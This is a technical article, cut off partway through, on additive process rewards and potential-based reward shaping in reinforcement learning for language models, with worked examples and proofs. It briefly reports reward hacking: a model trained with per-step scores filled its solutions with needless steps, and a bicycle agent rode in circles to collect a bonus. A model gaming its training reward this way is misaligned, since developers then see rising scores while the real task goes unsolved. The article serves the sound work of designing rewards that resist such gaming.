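# Additive process rewards and policy-invariant reward shaping in reinforcement learning for language models

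## Step rewards and answer rewards in language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a reward function scores the result, and an optimiser adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. A language model acts by writing a response to a prompt. Developers apply the method to models that can already write fluent text, and they use it heavily for mathematics and programming, where a short program can compare the final answer with a reference solution or run the code against tests. Such a check produces one score for the whole response. A response to a hard problem may contain dozens of reasoning steps, and a developer can reward those as well. Step rewards give the optimiser more feedback, but they also change what earns reward. If they are large enough, the response with the highest total reward may have a wrong answer.

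### Text generation as a decision problem

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes text generation in terms of reinforcement learning's states, actions and transitions. The state sₜ is the prompt together with every token (a word or fragment of a word) written so far, and the action aₜ is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is always the old text with the new token at its end. The policy, written π(a | s), is the probability of each action in each state, which is what a language model computes. An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the response, when the model emits an end marker or reaches a length limit.

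Each state contains the whole text, so it has only one history. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, with the prompt at the root and a finished response at the end of each branch. With a vocabulary of V tokens and a maximum length of H, the tree has about V^H states, so any learned scoring model must score texts unlike those in its training data. Pan and colleagues point out that the policy moves further from those data as training goes on.

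A response can also be divided into reasoning steps, which are coarser units than tokens. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, write the same solution both as a sequence of T tokens and as a sequence of K steps, and call the text up to the end of step k a prefix. Software finds the step boundaries by fixed rules, such as requiring a strict format or looking for special tokens. Where a step ends is partly a convention. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, list some methods that merge neighbouring steps and others that place the boundaries according to the model's confidence. The convention matters once steps carry rewards, because the model can write the same argument in four steps or in thirteen.

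The return is the sum of all rewards over one response. Classical reinforcement learning multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so early rewards count for more. Language-model training almost always sets γ to 1. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the reward applies to the whole response, so discounting would weight tokens by their position for no good reason. He adds that discounting may become relevant again for models that browse the web or run code over many turns.

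### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

The model receives an outcome reward once, for the finished response, usually for a correct final answer. In the decision problem, this reward is zero at every token except the last. The model receives a process reward for a single step of a response, at the last token of that step. Tokens that don't end a step earn no process reward.

Programs can often check an answer but seldom the reasoning behind it, so developers train a process reward model (PRM) to score each step of a response. A PRM is usually a language model with a modified output. It reads the prompt, the earlier steps and the current step, and returns a score, commonly a probability between 0 and 1. It is trained on solutions in which every step is labelled 1 (good) or 0 (bad). For a label y and a predicted probability p that the step is good, the usual loss for one step is −[y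 log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the PRM gives a high probability to the step's label. A score of 0.9 then means that the PRM gives the step a 90 per cent chance of being good by the standard of whoever or whatever made the labels.

Step labels can come from people. PRM800K, a dataset by Lightman and colleagues, contains human judgements of individual steps in solutions to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. According to Pan and colleagues, annotators were sent convincing but wrong solutions first, because labels are expensive and a process reward model (PRM) learns most from those solutions. Such labelling schemes commonly give a step +1 if it is correct, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if it is wrong. Lambert notes that these labels record whether a step is correct, not whether the solution is progressing toward the answer.

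The cheaper method needs no human reader. A language model writes several continuations of a prefix, each ending in a final answer, and a program counts how many answers are correct. Math-Shepherd, an early system of this type, can turn the count into a label in two ways. The hard estimate is 1 if any continuation succeeds, and the soft estimate is the fraction that succeed. If two of eight continuations reach the right answer, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. The method works only for problems with a known answer, and generating the continuations takes a lot of computing. Pan and colleagues also report that labels for early steps are less accurate, because much of the solution is still undecided, and that a continuation may reach the right answer through invalid reasoning, which gives credit to a bad prefix.

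Human labels and sampled labels measure different things. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels for a step's correctness from labels for its value, meaning the chance that the solution will end well from there, and observe that a logically correct step need not raise that chance. For example, restating the problem is correct but makes no progress toward the answer. A PRM with human labels may score the restatement highly every time it occurs, whereas sampled labels would give it about the same score as the text before it.

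The value function V(s) is the expected sum of future rewards from state s under a given policy. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the soft label of a prefix is a sampled estimate of V for the model that wrote the continuations. A PRM fitted to such labels is then roughly a frozen value function, since the labels stay the same while the policy changes during training.

### From rewards to updates

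The training methods in common use are policy gradient methods. The model writes a batch of responses, each token gets a number for how well things turned out, and the optimiser shifts the model's parameters so that tokens with positive numbers become more probable in their contexts and tokens with negative numbers less probable. In symbols, the gradient of the expected return J is

∇J = E[ Σₜ Ψₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

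where E is the average over responses that the current policy writes, ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction in parameter space that makes token aₜ more likely, and Ψₜ is the number attached to that token.

Several choices of Ψₜ give the same average gradient but differ in how much it varies between batches. The simplest is the return of the whole response. A token cannot affect earlier rewards, so those rewards only add noise. The reward-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end of the response, can therefore replace the return. For example, if a response has three steps with rewards 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and then an outcome reward of 1, its return is 2.0, while its reward-to-go is 2.0 at the first step, 1.8 at the second and 1.3 at the third.

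Subtracting a baseline from the return, or from the reward-to-go, reduces the noise further. A baseline is a quantity that does not depend on the current action. Subtracting it leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so shifting the return by the same amount for every token has no net effect. The natural baseline is the value function. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average from the same state. In text generation, where the next state is certain and γ is 1, the advantage is A(sₜ, aₜ) = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ). If the model solves a problem 40 per cent of the time from one prefix and 70 per cent of the time after a certain next step, that step has an advantage of 0.3 under an outcome reward of 1, even though the step itself received no reward.

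Most objectives also include a KL penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. For a response y to a prompt x, the penalty is β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)). Its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The penalty keeps the model close to text that the scoring models can evaluate. According to Lambert, training on checkable answers now uses the penalty less than training on human preferences did, and many such runs switch it off.

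Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages with a learned critic, a second network that is usually as large as the policy. The critic predicts the remaining reward from the text so far, which gives each token its own baseline and advantage. PPO trains the critic alongside the policy, using the returns from the policy's own responses. PPO also limits how far the policy can move on one batch. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the response. Once that ratio is beyond a small margin around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, the token's gradient drops to zero.

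Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) removes the critic, which saves the memory an extra model would need and avoids the difficulty of training it. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean. The standard version then divides this by the group's standard deviation. If one of four responses is correct and has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0, the mean is 0.25, so before the division the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. With an outcome reward, every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio. It usually adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, while PPO implementations tend to subtract it from each token's reward.

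### The case for step rewards, and the difficulty

With an outcome reward alone and γ equal to 1, the reward-to-go is the same at every token. A correct solution of forty steps may contain one decisive idea, a few detours and an error that the model later repaired, and GRPO makes all of them more likely. If a wrong solution's only error is a slip in the last line, GRPO also makes the thirty-nine sound steps before it less likely. This is the credit assignment problem, in which a single reward at the end of a long response does not show which steps led to it. The differences average out over enough samples, since good steps appear more often in successful responses, but long responses take a lot of compute to generate. The problem is worse on the hardest questions, because if every response in a GRPO group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the outcome reward contributes nothing to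 the update. A PRM would still score some of those attempts above others. It could also give a lower score to a response that reached the right answer by bad reasoning, which an answer check would accept.

The evidence that PRMs help is stronger outside training than within it. In the evidence that Liu and colleagues survey, PRMs are often better at picking among a fixed model's candidate solutions than models that score only the complete response. Their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear, and outcome rewards sometimes work better. One reason is reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the intended performance stays level or falls. For instance, when Gao and colleagues trained a model with a score for each step, it filled its solutions with needless steps. A PRM's errors matter much less when picking among finished solutions than in training, because training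 keeps pushing the model toward whatever the PRM overrates.

Much depends on how the step scores enter the objective. The direct way is the additive process reward: process rewards summed into the return with no correction, so that the best policy may change. Gao and colleagues write the resulting objective for a question q and a solution s as the expected value of

Correct(q, s) + α Σₖ r(q, p⁽ᵏ⁾) − β log(π(s | q) / π_ref(s | q))

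where Correct is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the PRM's score for the prefix p⁽ᵏ⁾ that ends with step k, and α is the weight of the step scores. Nothing in this sum guarantees that the solution with the highest total has the right answer.

An additive process reward is a type of shaping reward, which is any extra reward F added to the original reward R to guide learning. Some other shaping rewards cancel over a whole response. The standard construction of this kind is potential-based shaping, which assigns a number to each state and rewards changes in that number. Its advantage is policy invariance, meaning that the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies.

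A developer who adds step rewards has to decide whether to let them change which policy is optimal. If the outcome reward captures everything the developer wants, changing the optimum can only do harm, so the step rewards should affect only how fast the model learns. If the answer check also passes lucky guesses and broken arguments, the developer may want the step rewards to change the optimum.

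Two invented responses to the same prompt illustrate the problem. Response A is correct and has 4 steps, each with a PRM score of 0.9. Response B is wrong and has 13 steps, each with a score of 0.7. A correct answer receives a reward of 5, a wrong answer receives 0, and the step scores have weight 1.

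## Potential-based shaping: the theorem and its conditions

Response B has the higher total, 9.1 against 8.6 for response A, so training would favour the wrong answer. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) had the same problem when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle. They gave it extra reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected the bonus on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

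A ring of three states is enough to reproduce the problem. The agent starts at A and can move forward from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. From C it can also move to the goal, which gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of −1. Without discounting, going straight to the goal has a return of 98, and each extra lap of the ring lowers the return by 3. Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move around the ring. Each extra lap then raises the return by 3 × (3 − 1) = 6, so the agent never leaves. Circling is still better with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, because circling forever has a return of 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200, while going straight to the goal has a return of about 102.

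Suppose the designer instead gives each state a number, Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 3 and Φ(C) = 6, and adds the change in Φ to the reward for each move. The moves from A to B and from B to C still earn a bonus of 3 each, but the move from C back to A now carries an extra penalty of 6. These additions sum to zero over a lap, so the lap has a total reward of −3, as it did originally.

The penalty for decreases in potential is essential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents to cross small grid worlds with a bonus that rewarded increases in potential and ignored decreases. Around any closed loop where the potential varies, this bonus adds up to half the total absolute change in potential, which is always positive. They calculated that an agent moving back and forth between two neighbouring cells could collect a discounted total of about 2.0,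 whereas reaching the goal yields less than 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that differences of potentials are always safe. Their theorem concerns Markov decision processes, which are decision problems where the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. Take any such problem with reward R and discount factor γ, and choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. For each move from s to s′, add the shaping reward

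F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A policy is then optimal for R + F exactly when it is optimal for R. The theorem does not require Φ to be accurate or even sensible.

The proof is a cancellation. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last occurs twice, with a plus sign when the agent arrives at the state and a minus sign when it leaves. If G is the original return of the path, the shaped return is therefore G′ = G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), an identity that *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also uses. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer can remove the term by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. Either way, G′ = G − Φ(s₀). Averaging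 over the paths that a policy π produces from state s gives

V′^π(s) = V^π(s) − Φ(s).

The subtracted number depends on the agent's starting state but not on its actions. A policy that beats another by 5 under the original reward therefore also beats it by 5 under the shaped reward. Shaping preserves the whole ranking of policies, so, as Klassen remarks, near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

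We can check this on the ring with γ = 0.99 and a potential of zero at the goal. The best plan from B has an original value of −1 + 0.99 × 100 = 98. Under shaping, the move from B to C earns −1 + 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 1.94 and the move from C to the goal earns 100 − 6 = 94. The shaped value is 1.94 + 0.99 × 94 = 95, which is 98 − Φ(B).

The proof in Klassen's slides reaches the same result one state at a time. It uses the optimal Q-value Q*(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

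Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets. The result is the Bellman equation of the shaped problem, with Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Since Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action stays the best.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any added reward that isn't a difference of potentials can make a suboptimal policy optimal in some problem. For example, suppose F gives Δ more reward for action a than for action b in a state where both lead to the same next state, which no difference of potentials can do. If the original reward is Δ/2 higher for b, then b is the better action, but adding F makes a better by Δ/2. Similarly, suppose there is no discounting and F adds up to a positive total Δ on each lap of a loop. If the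 original reward totals −Δ/2 per lap, circling loses reward in the original problem but gains it in the shaped one.

The converse still allows other bonuses to be harmless in particular environments. If the ring were a one-way road from A through B and C to the goal, every agent that arrived would have collected the same bonuses, and a bonus of 3 per move would not change the optimal policy. But the designer would need to know the layout first. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that only the potential form is safe for all transition dynamics, while wider families of rewards, including some that correct an arbitrary bonus, are safe under extra assumptions.

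### Discounting and the end of the episode

The cancellation needs the same γ in the shaping reward and in the return. Suppose the designer pays the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while the agent maximises a discounted return. The shaping total then contains an extra term,

(1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Φ(sₜ₊₁),

which pays the agent at every step in proportion to the potential of the state it enters. That is an additive reward for spending time in highly rated states. In the ring with γ = 0.99, it comes to 0.09 for the first lap, too little to outweigh the cost of moving. If the designer multiplies the potentials by 100, it comes to 8.94. Riding round for ever then has a return of about 201, against 105 for going straight to the goal.

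The potential at the end of an episode needs similar care. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it at the next move. When the episode ends there is no next move, so the agent keeps the last potential. The amount it keeps depends on its actions because, as Forbes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, an agent can influence the state it finishes in. The standard remedy, from Grzes (2017) in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, is to set the potential to zero at every terminal state.

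Shaping can change the optimal policy when terminal potentials are nonzero. For example, an agent at a fork in a road can go to the goal, for a reward of 1, or into a lay-by, for a reward of 0, and either choice ends the episode. The potential is 0.2 at the fork, 0.4 at the goal and 1.6 in the lay-by. With γ = 1, the shaped return is 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 for the goal and 0 + 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4 for the lay-by, so the optimal policy under shaping chooses the lay-by. If the designer sets both terminal potentials to zero, the returns become 0.8 and −0.2, and the goal is better by 1, as it was without shaping.

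Without discounting, any constant potential shared by all terminal states would work as well as zero, since it would add the same amount to every episode's return. With γ below 1, it adds γ^T times the constant, which depends on the episode's length, so the constant has to be zero. Bahrpeyma adds that a learned potential won't meet this condition on its own, so the designer must impose it. In text generation, that means overriding the learned score of the finished response.

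A time limit can stop an episode in a non-terminal state, and that state's potential then stays in the sum. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid worlds, γ was 0.99 and the limit was 324 steps, so the leftover was at most 0.99³²⁴, or about 4 per cent, of the largest potential. A shorter limit leaves a larger share. Some designers accept a changed optimum in exchange for faster learning, which is why the method in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) leaves terminal potentials non-zero.

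### Potentials that change during training

The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed Φ, but a designer may want to improve the potential as training produces better value estimates or new labels. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) extended the theorem to this case. Write Φₖ for the potential in force at step k, and let the shaping reward for that step be

Fₖ = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The shaping reward uses version k + 1 of the potential both when the agent arrives at s′ and when it leaves. The two terms for s′ therefore still cancel, however much the potential changes between versions, and the total is again the negative of the starting potential, plus a term for the end of the episode.

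Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether policy invariance holds when the potential changes during training. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) train a potential for robot tasks, using a vision-language model's judgements of which of two camera images is closer to the goal. They keep updating the potential during training and state that policy invariance still holds. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose a potential for language models that predicts how much text remains to be written. They warn that if the potential changes along with the policy, the standard guarantee "no longer applies directly", and they recommend freezing the potential. Their warning is theoretical, as they ran no reinforcement learning with it.

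Each statement is right about a different construction. Bahrpeyma's review distinguishes the constructions by which version of the potential enters the arrival and departure terms of the shaping reward. Under Devlin and Kudenko's pairing, invariance holds if the terminal potential is zero and each version uses only information available at that step. Invariance also holds if the designer recomputes both terms of every stored reward with the latest potential, because the result is the 1999 construction with a new fixed Φ. It fails if a stored reward keeps its old departure term and receives a new arrival term. For example, if an update raises a state's potential from 2 to 5 and there is no discounting, an agent that passes through the state gains 5 on arrival and loses 2 on departure, for a net gain of 3 from the visit alone.

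Müller and Kudenko's algorithm recomputes the stored shaping rewards after every update and sets the terminal potential to zero. Their claim therefore holds for each version of the potential, though it follows from the theorem for fixed potentials, not from the 2012 result they cite. As the potential changes, the agent faces a series of shaped problems with the same optimal policies but different values, and neither theorem shows that learning will converge.

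Zhang and colleagues are right that the 1999 theorem covers only a fixed potential. Their own potential estimates remaining length under the policy that wrote the training responses, so updating it during training would make it depend on the learner. Bahrpeyma argues that for such potentials, the 2012 argument applies to an enlarged problem whose state includes the learner's parameters, and doesn't establish invariance in the original problem. Freezing the potential avoids this difficulty. Using one version for a whole batch of responses is a weaker safeguard. The objective behind each batch has the original optimum, but the critic has to adjust whenever the version changes.

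Müller and Kudenko also measured how much a wrong potential harms learning. On simulated robot-arm tasks, they used the vision-language model's judgements either as a potential or as a reward added directly to the task reward. Direct addition interfered with learning in three of the five main tasks, where wrong judgements could lead the agent to settle on a poor policy. With the potential, the agent learned faster than with the task reward alone in all five. On two further tasks, the judgements were right less than half the time, no better than always choosing the same image, but the agent still did slightly better with the potential than with the task reward alone.

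In another experiment, they replaced the vision-language model with a simulated labeller whose accuracy they could set. Even when every label was wrong, the agents still learned to optimise the task reward, although runs with misleading labels tended to start more slowly. The main comparisons used only five runs per setting, so small differences between the learning curves mean little. The results still fit the theorem, because errors that changed the outcome under direct addition mostly slowed learning under the potential form.

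### Learning speed and finite training

The theorem concerns the best policy, which a finite training run may never reach. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, worked out what shaping does along the way for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts the entry Q(s, a) by a fraction of the error

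δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

Wiewiora compared a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts from a table Q₀ with a learner that receives none and starts from Q₀ + Φ. Given the same experience, the two make identical updates at every step. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error, and the second learner's error contains the same amount because its entries for s′ and s started higher by Φ(s′) and Φ(s).

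In the ring, with γ = 1 and Q₀ zero everywhere, the shaped learner's error on the first move from A to B is (−1 + 3) + 0 − 0 = 2. The unshaped learner's error is also −1 + 3 − 0 = 2, where the 3 is its initial estimate for B. The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The common rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between action values, so the two learners also behave identically.

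A potential is thus an initial guess about the value of each state. With enough experience, a learner corrects a bad guess, which is why shaping preserves the optimal policy. Until then, the guess can speed up or slow down learning. Wiewiora notes that when the initial Q-values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to find a goal. In deterministic problems, optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time. The equivalence between shaping and initialization is exact when Q-values are stored in a table, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it for neural networks, where changing one estimate also changes others.

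The ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, as Ng, Harada and Russell observed. With Φ = V*, the shaped reward for a move is R + γV*(s′) − V*(s). Its average is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, use the term "reward horizon" for the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. They designed an algorithm that needs exponentially more experience as the horizon grows, but the amount doesn't depend on the total number of states. A good potential speeds up learning by shortening the horizon. They also point out that the invariance theorem doesn't establish which shaping rewards speed up learning and which delay it.

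In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues found only a marginal gain in learning speed from potential-based shaping. They used PPO to train a simulated humanoid robot to run, with a basic reward mostly for following commanded velocities. They compared this reward alone with two versions that added shaping terms for upright posture, body height and joint position, either directly or as differences of potentials. They trained each version ten times, and all three reached similar performance within 1,000 updates. Training with the potential form was slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher basic reward.

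The larger benefits were in consistency and tuning. The variance between the ten runs ended at 0.95 with the potential form, 1.91 with direct shaping and 2.03 with no shaping. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value, results with the potential form changed far less. With large direct weights, the robot optimised the shaping terms at the expense of running well. Even at the tuned weights, the potential form left the robot freer to depart from the target body height of 0.60 metres. It averaged 0.639 metres, compared with 0.596 metres under direct shaping.

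The benchmark doesn't test the theorem exactly, because Jeon and colleagues set γ to 1 in the shaping term but kept 0.99 for the PPO advantage. They found that discounting the shaping term made learning unstable, and they acknowledge that their choice gives up strict invariance. The mismatch adds about a hundredth of the potential to the reward at each step, while direct shaping adds all of it, so the potential-based form was still much closer to invariant. Robots trained without shaping tended to run with their legs turned inward and often failed in fast turns, and both kinds of shaping corrected the gait. With potential-based shaping, some of that change may come from the mismatch, but even an exactly invariant reward can lead a finite training run to a different policy, because it changes what the agent tries early on.

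Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the matching discount and the zero terminal potential, and found that learning speed still depended heavily on the choice of potential. Their agents, also trained with PPO, had to reach a goal through a single gap in a line of lava while seeing only the nearby cells. Some agents received a potential based on the shortest open path to the goal, and others received one based on straight-line distance. Over ten runs per condition, agents with the shortest-path potential learned faster than agents with the task reward alone. The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning speed, since it often draws the agent towards the lava.

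The straight-line potential also more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials were zero at terminal states and negative everywhere else, so stepping into lava raised the potential to zero. Halfway to the goal, that step earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. The advantage disappears over a whole episode, because every episode that ends in lava or at the goal has the same discounted shaping total. But an untrained agent that has rarely reached the goal has little evidence of this.

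On a simpler course with a smaller field of view and a wall instead of lava, several agents with the shortest-path potential got stuck in loops and never learned the task. The discount may have been one cause, because an agent that stands still receives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ(s), which is a small bonus if the potential is negative. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore added a constant to the potential at every non-terminal state, which turned the bonus into a small penalty and left the ranking of policies almost unchanged. Some agents still got stuck, so the bonus can't fully explain the failures.

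## The theorem applied to text generation

The bonus of 3 for each forward move around the ring is not a difference of potentials, because it does not cancel over a lap. A language model never returns to an earlier state, because every token makes the text longer. On text, therefore, every step reward is a difference of potentials for some Φ, even the additive process reward that favoured response B. Having this form does not by itself guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. That guarantee depends entirely on the terminal condition, which requires the potential to be zero (or the same constant) at every finished response to a prompt.

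### One path to every prefix

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree, so only one path leads to each text. A robot arm, by contrast, can reach the same position through many motions. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026), a paper about PPO, points out that text generation keeps this tree structure even when a model uses tools. A search engine may return text that the model could not predict, but the context records that text.

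None of the papers discussed here draws the consequence for step rewards on text, but the derivation is short. Let f(s, s′) be any reward for extending the text s to s′. It could be a PRM score, a bonus for long words or a random number. Define Φ(s) as the sum of all the rewards f collected between the prompt and s, with Φ = 0 at the prompt. Only one path leads to s, so this sum is a single number for each text. If γ is 1, then

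Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = f(s, s′),

because the two sums differ only by the latest reward. For γ below 1, the construction needs older rewards to count for more. Write fᵢ for the reward at step i and set Φ(sₜ) = Σ fᵢ/γ^(t−i), summing over the steps i before t. Then γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ) is again exactly fₜ. In the ring, the same definition fails at once, since the sum at A would be 0, 9 or 18 depending on the number of laps.

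The nearest published result is in *Calculus on MDPs*, which calls a reward finitely conservative if any two finite paths with the same start, end and length have the same discounted total. Differences of potentials always have this property. On a tree, every reward has it, because at most one path leads from one state to another.

The paper also defines a stricter property. It calls a reward conservative if any two infinite paths from the same starting state have the same discounted total. If the agent can choose the next state, a shaping reward preserves the optimal policies under every original reward exactly when the shaping reward is conservative. To apply this to text, we can treat a finished response as a state that leads only to itself and gives no further reward. The condition then requires all responses to a prompt to receive the same total shaping reward.

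This treatment also shows where the 1999 theorem's guarantee fails. If a finished response with potential Φ(s_T) looped forever, each further step would add a shaping reward of γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T). For γ below 1, the discounted sum of these rewards would be −γ^T Φ(s_T), which cancels the term left over at the end of the text. Language-model training stops counting rewards at the end of the response, so it leaves out the rewards that would cancel this term.

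A model generating text can collect extra bonuses by padding, much as an agent on the ring does by circling, because each needless step produces a new state with a new score. The model can't collect the bonus for the same state twice, so every bonus on text is a one-time bonus. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) considered one-time bonuses in a study where language models wrote reward functions for agents in grid worlds. It observes that a one-time bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which paths the agent prefers, and it claims no invariance for its rewards.

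### Deducting the score at the last step

The accumulated score rises in four steps of 0.9 to 3.6 for response A, and in thirteen steps of 0.7 to 9.1 for response B. These final values are the terminal potentials, and the difference between them puts the wrong answer ahead.

The fix is to set the potential of every finished response to zero, which changes only the last step's reward. In the proofs of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the shaping reward for a move into a terminal state is −Φ(s), the negative of the potential just before the end. Response A therefore receives 0.9 for each of its first three steps and −2.7 for the fourth. Response B receives 0.7 for each of its first twelve steps and −8.4 for the thirteenth. Each response's shaping rewards sum to zero, so adding the outcome rewards of 5 and 0 gives totals of 5 for A and 0 for B, the same as without step scores. A programmer can get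 the same result by giving every step its full score and subtracting the accumulated score, 3.6 for A or 9.1 for B, at the last token.

With discounting, the deduction has to be larger because it comes later than the rewards it cancels. If γ is 0.99 per step, response B's last reward must be about −8.97. The deduction must also apply to responses that stop at the length limit without an end marker. Otherwise, a model that generated text until the limit would keep all the rewards it had collected.

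Some papers on language models and other transformer agents state the condition correctly. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) allows the potential to depend on the agent's whole history, but requires it to be zero after the final turn. Zhang and colleagues note that when terminal potentials are zero, shaping with their length-based potential doesn't directly reward a response for being short.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

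So far the best policy has been the one with the highest expected return. With a KL penalty, the best policy spreads its probability over many responses, and the summed shaping reward has an exact effect on each of them. For one prompt, the penalised objective is

E[ R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ],

where R(y) is the reward for response y. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives its maximum by comparing π with the distribution

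π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β log Z minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from π*. That divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimal policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the same formula.

Now add a shaping reward whose sum over the response is F(y), with γ equal to 1. The papers discussed here do not write out the next formula, but it follows from replacing R by R + F:

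π_F(y) = π*(y) exp(F(y)/β) / Z_F,

where Z_F is the average of exp(F(y)/β) over responses drawn from π*. The new optimum is the old one with each probability multiplied by exp(F(y)/β), then rescaled so that the total is 1.

If β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, the outcome reward alone makes A e^5, or about 148, times as likely as B. Adding the summed step scores, 3.6 for A and 9.1 for B, multiplies the odds of B over A by e^5.5, or about 245, so the optimal policy writes B about 1.65 times as often as A. Counting only these two responses, A's share falls from more than 99 per cent to about 38 per cent.

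A stronger penalty weakens both effects but does not change their order. With β = 10, the factors are 1.65 for A and 1.73 for B, so B keeps a slight advantage. With β = 0.1, B's factor is e^5, or about 148, times A's. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference model but does not separate the reliable part of the reward from the unreliable part.

The formula also shows that, under a KL penalty, adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged exactly when F depends only on the prompt. If F is the same for every response to a prompt, the factor exp(F/β) is a constant that cancels in the rescaling. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) restates this as a lemma from the original work on direct preference optimisation: two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty. Conversely, a language model gives every response some probability,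 however small, so if F differs between two responses to the same prompt, their relative probabilities change.

Without the penalty, a wider range of bonuses can be added to a particular outcome reward without making a wrong response optimal. Suppose a correct answer earns 5, a wrong one earns 0, and the summed bonus always lies between 0 and 4.9. Every correct response then scores higher than every wrong one. But the bonus still determines which correct responses score highest, so a policy that spreads its probability over all of them is no longer optimal.

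### Testing published claims

We can test a claim of invariance by adding up the extra reward each response receives and checking whether the sum is the same for every response to the prompt. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) claim invariance for a method that spreads a reward model's score over the tokens of a response. They use the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much it draws on each token in computing the score. If the score is r and the weight of token t is αₜ, that token receives a bonus of αₜr, and the response still receives the usual r at the end. To prove invariance, they define Φ as r times the sum of the weights so far and note that each token's bonus is the change in Φ from adding that token.

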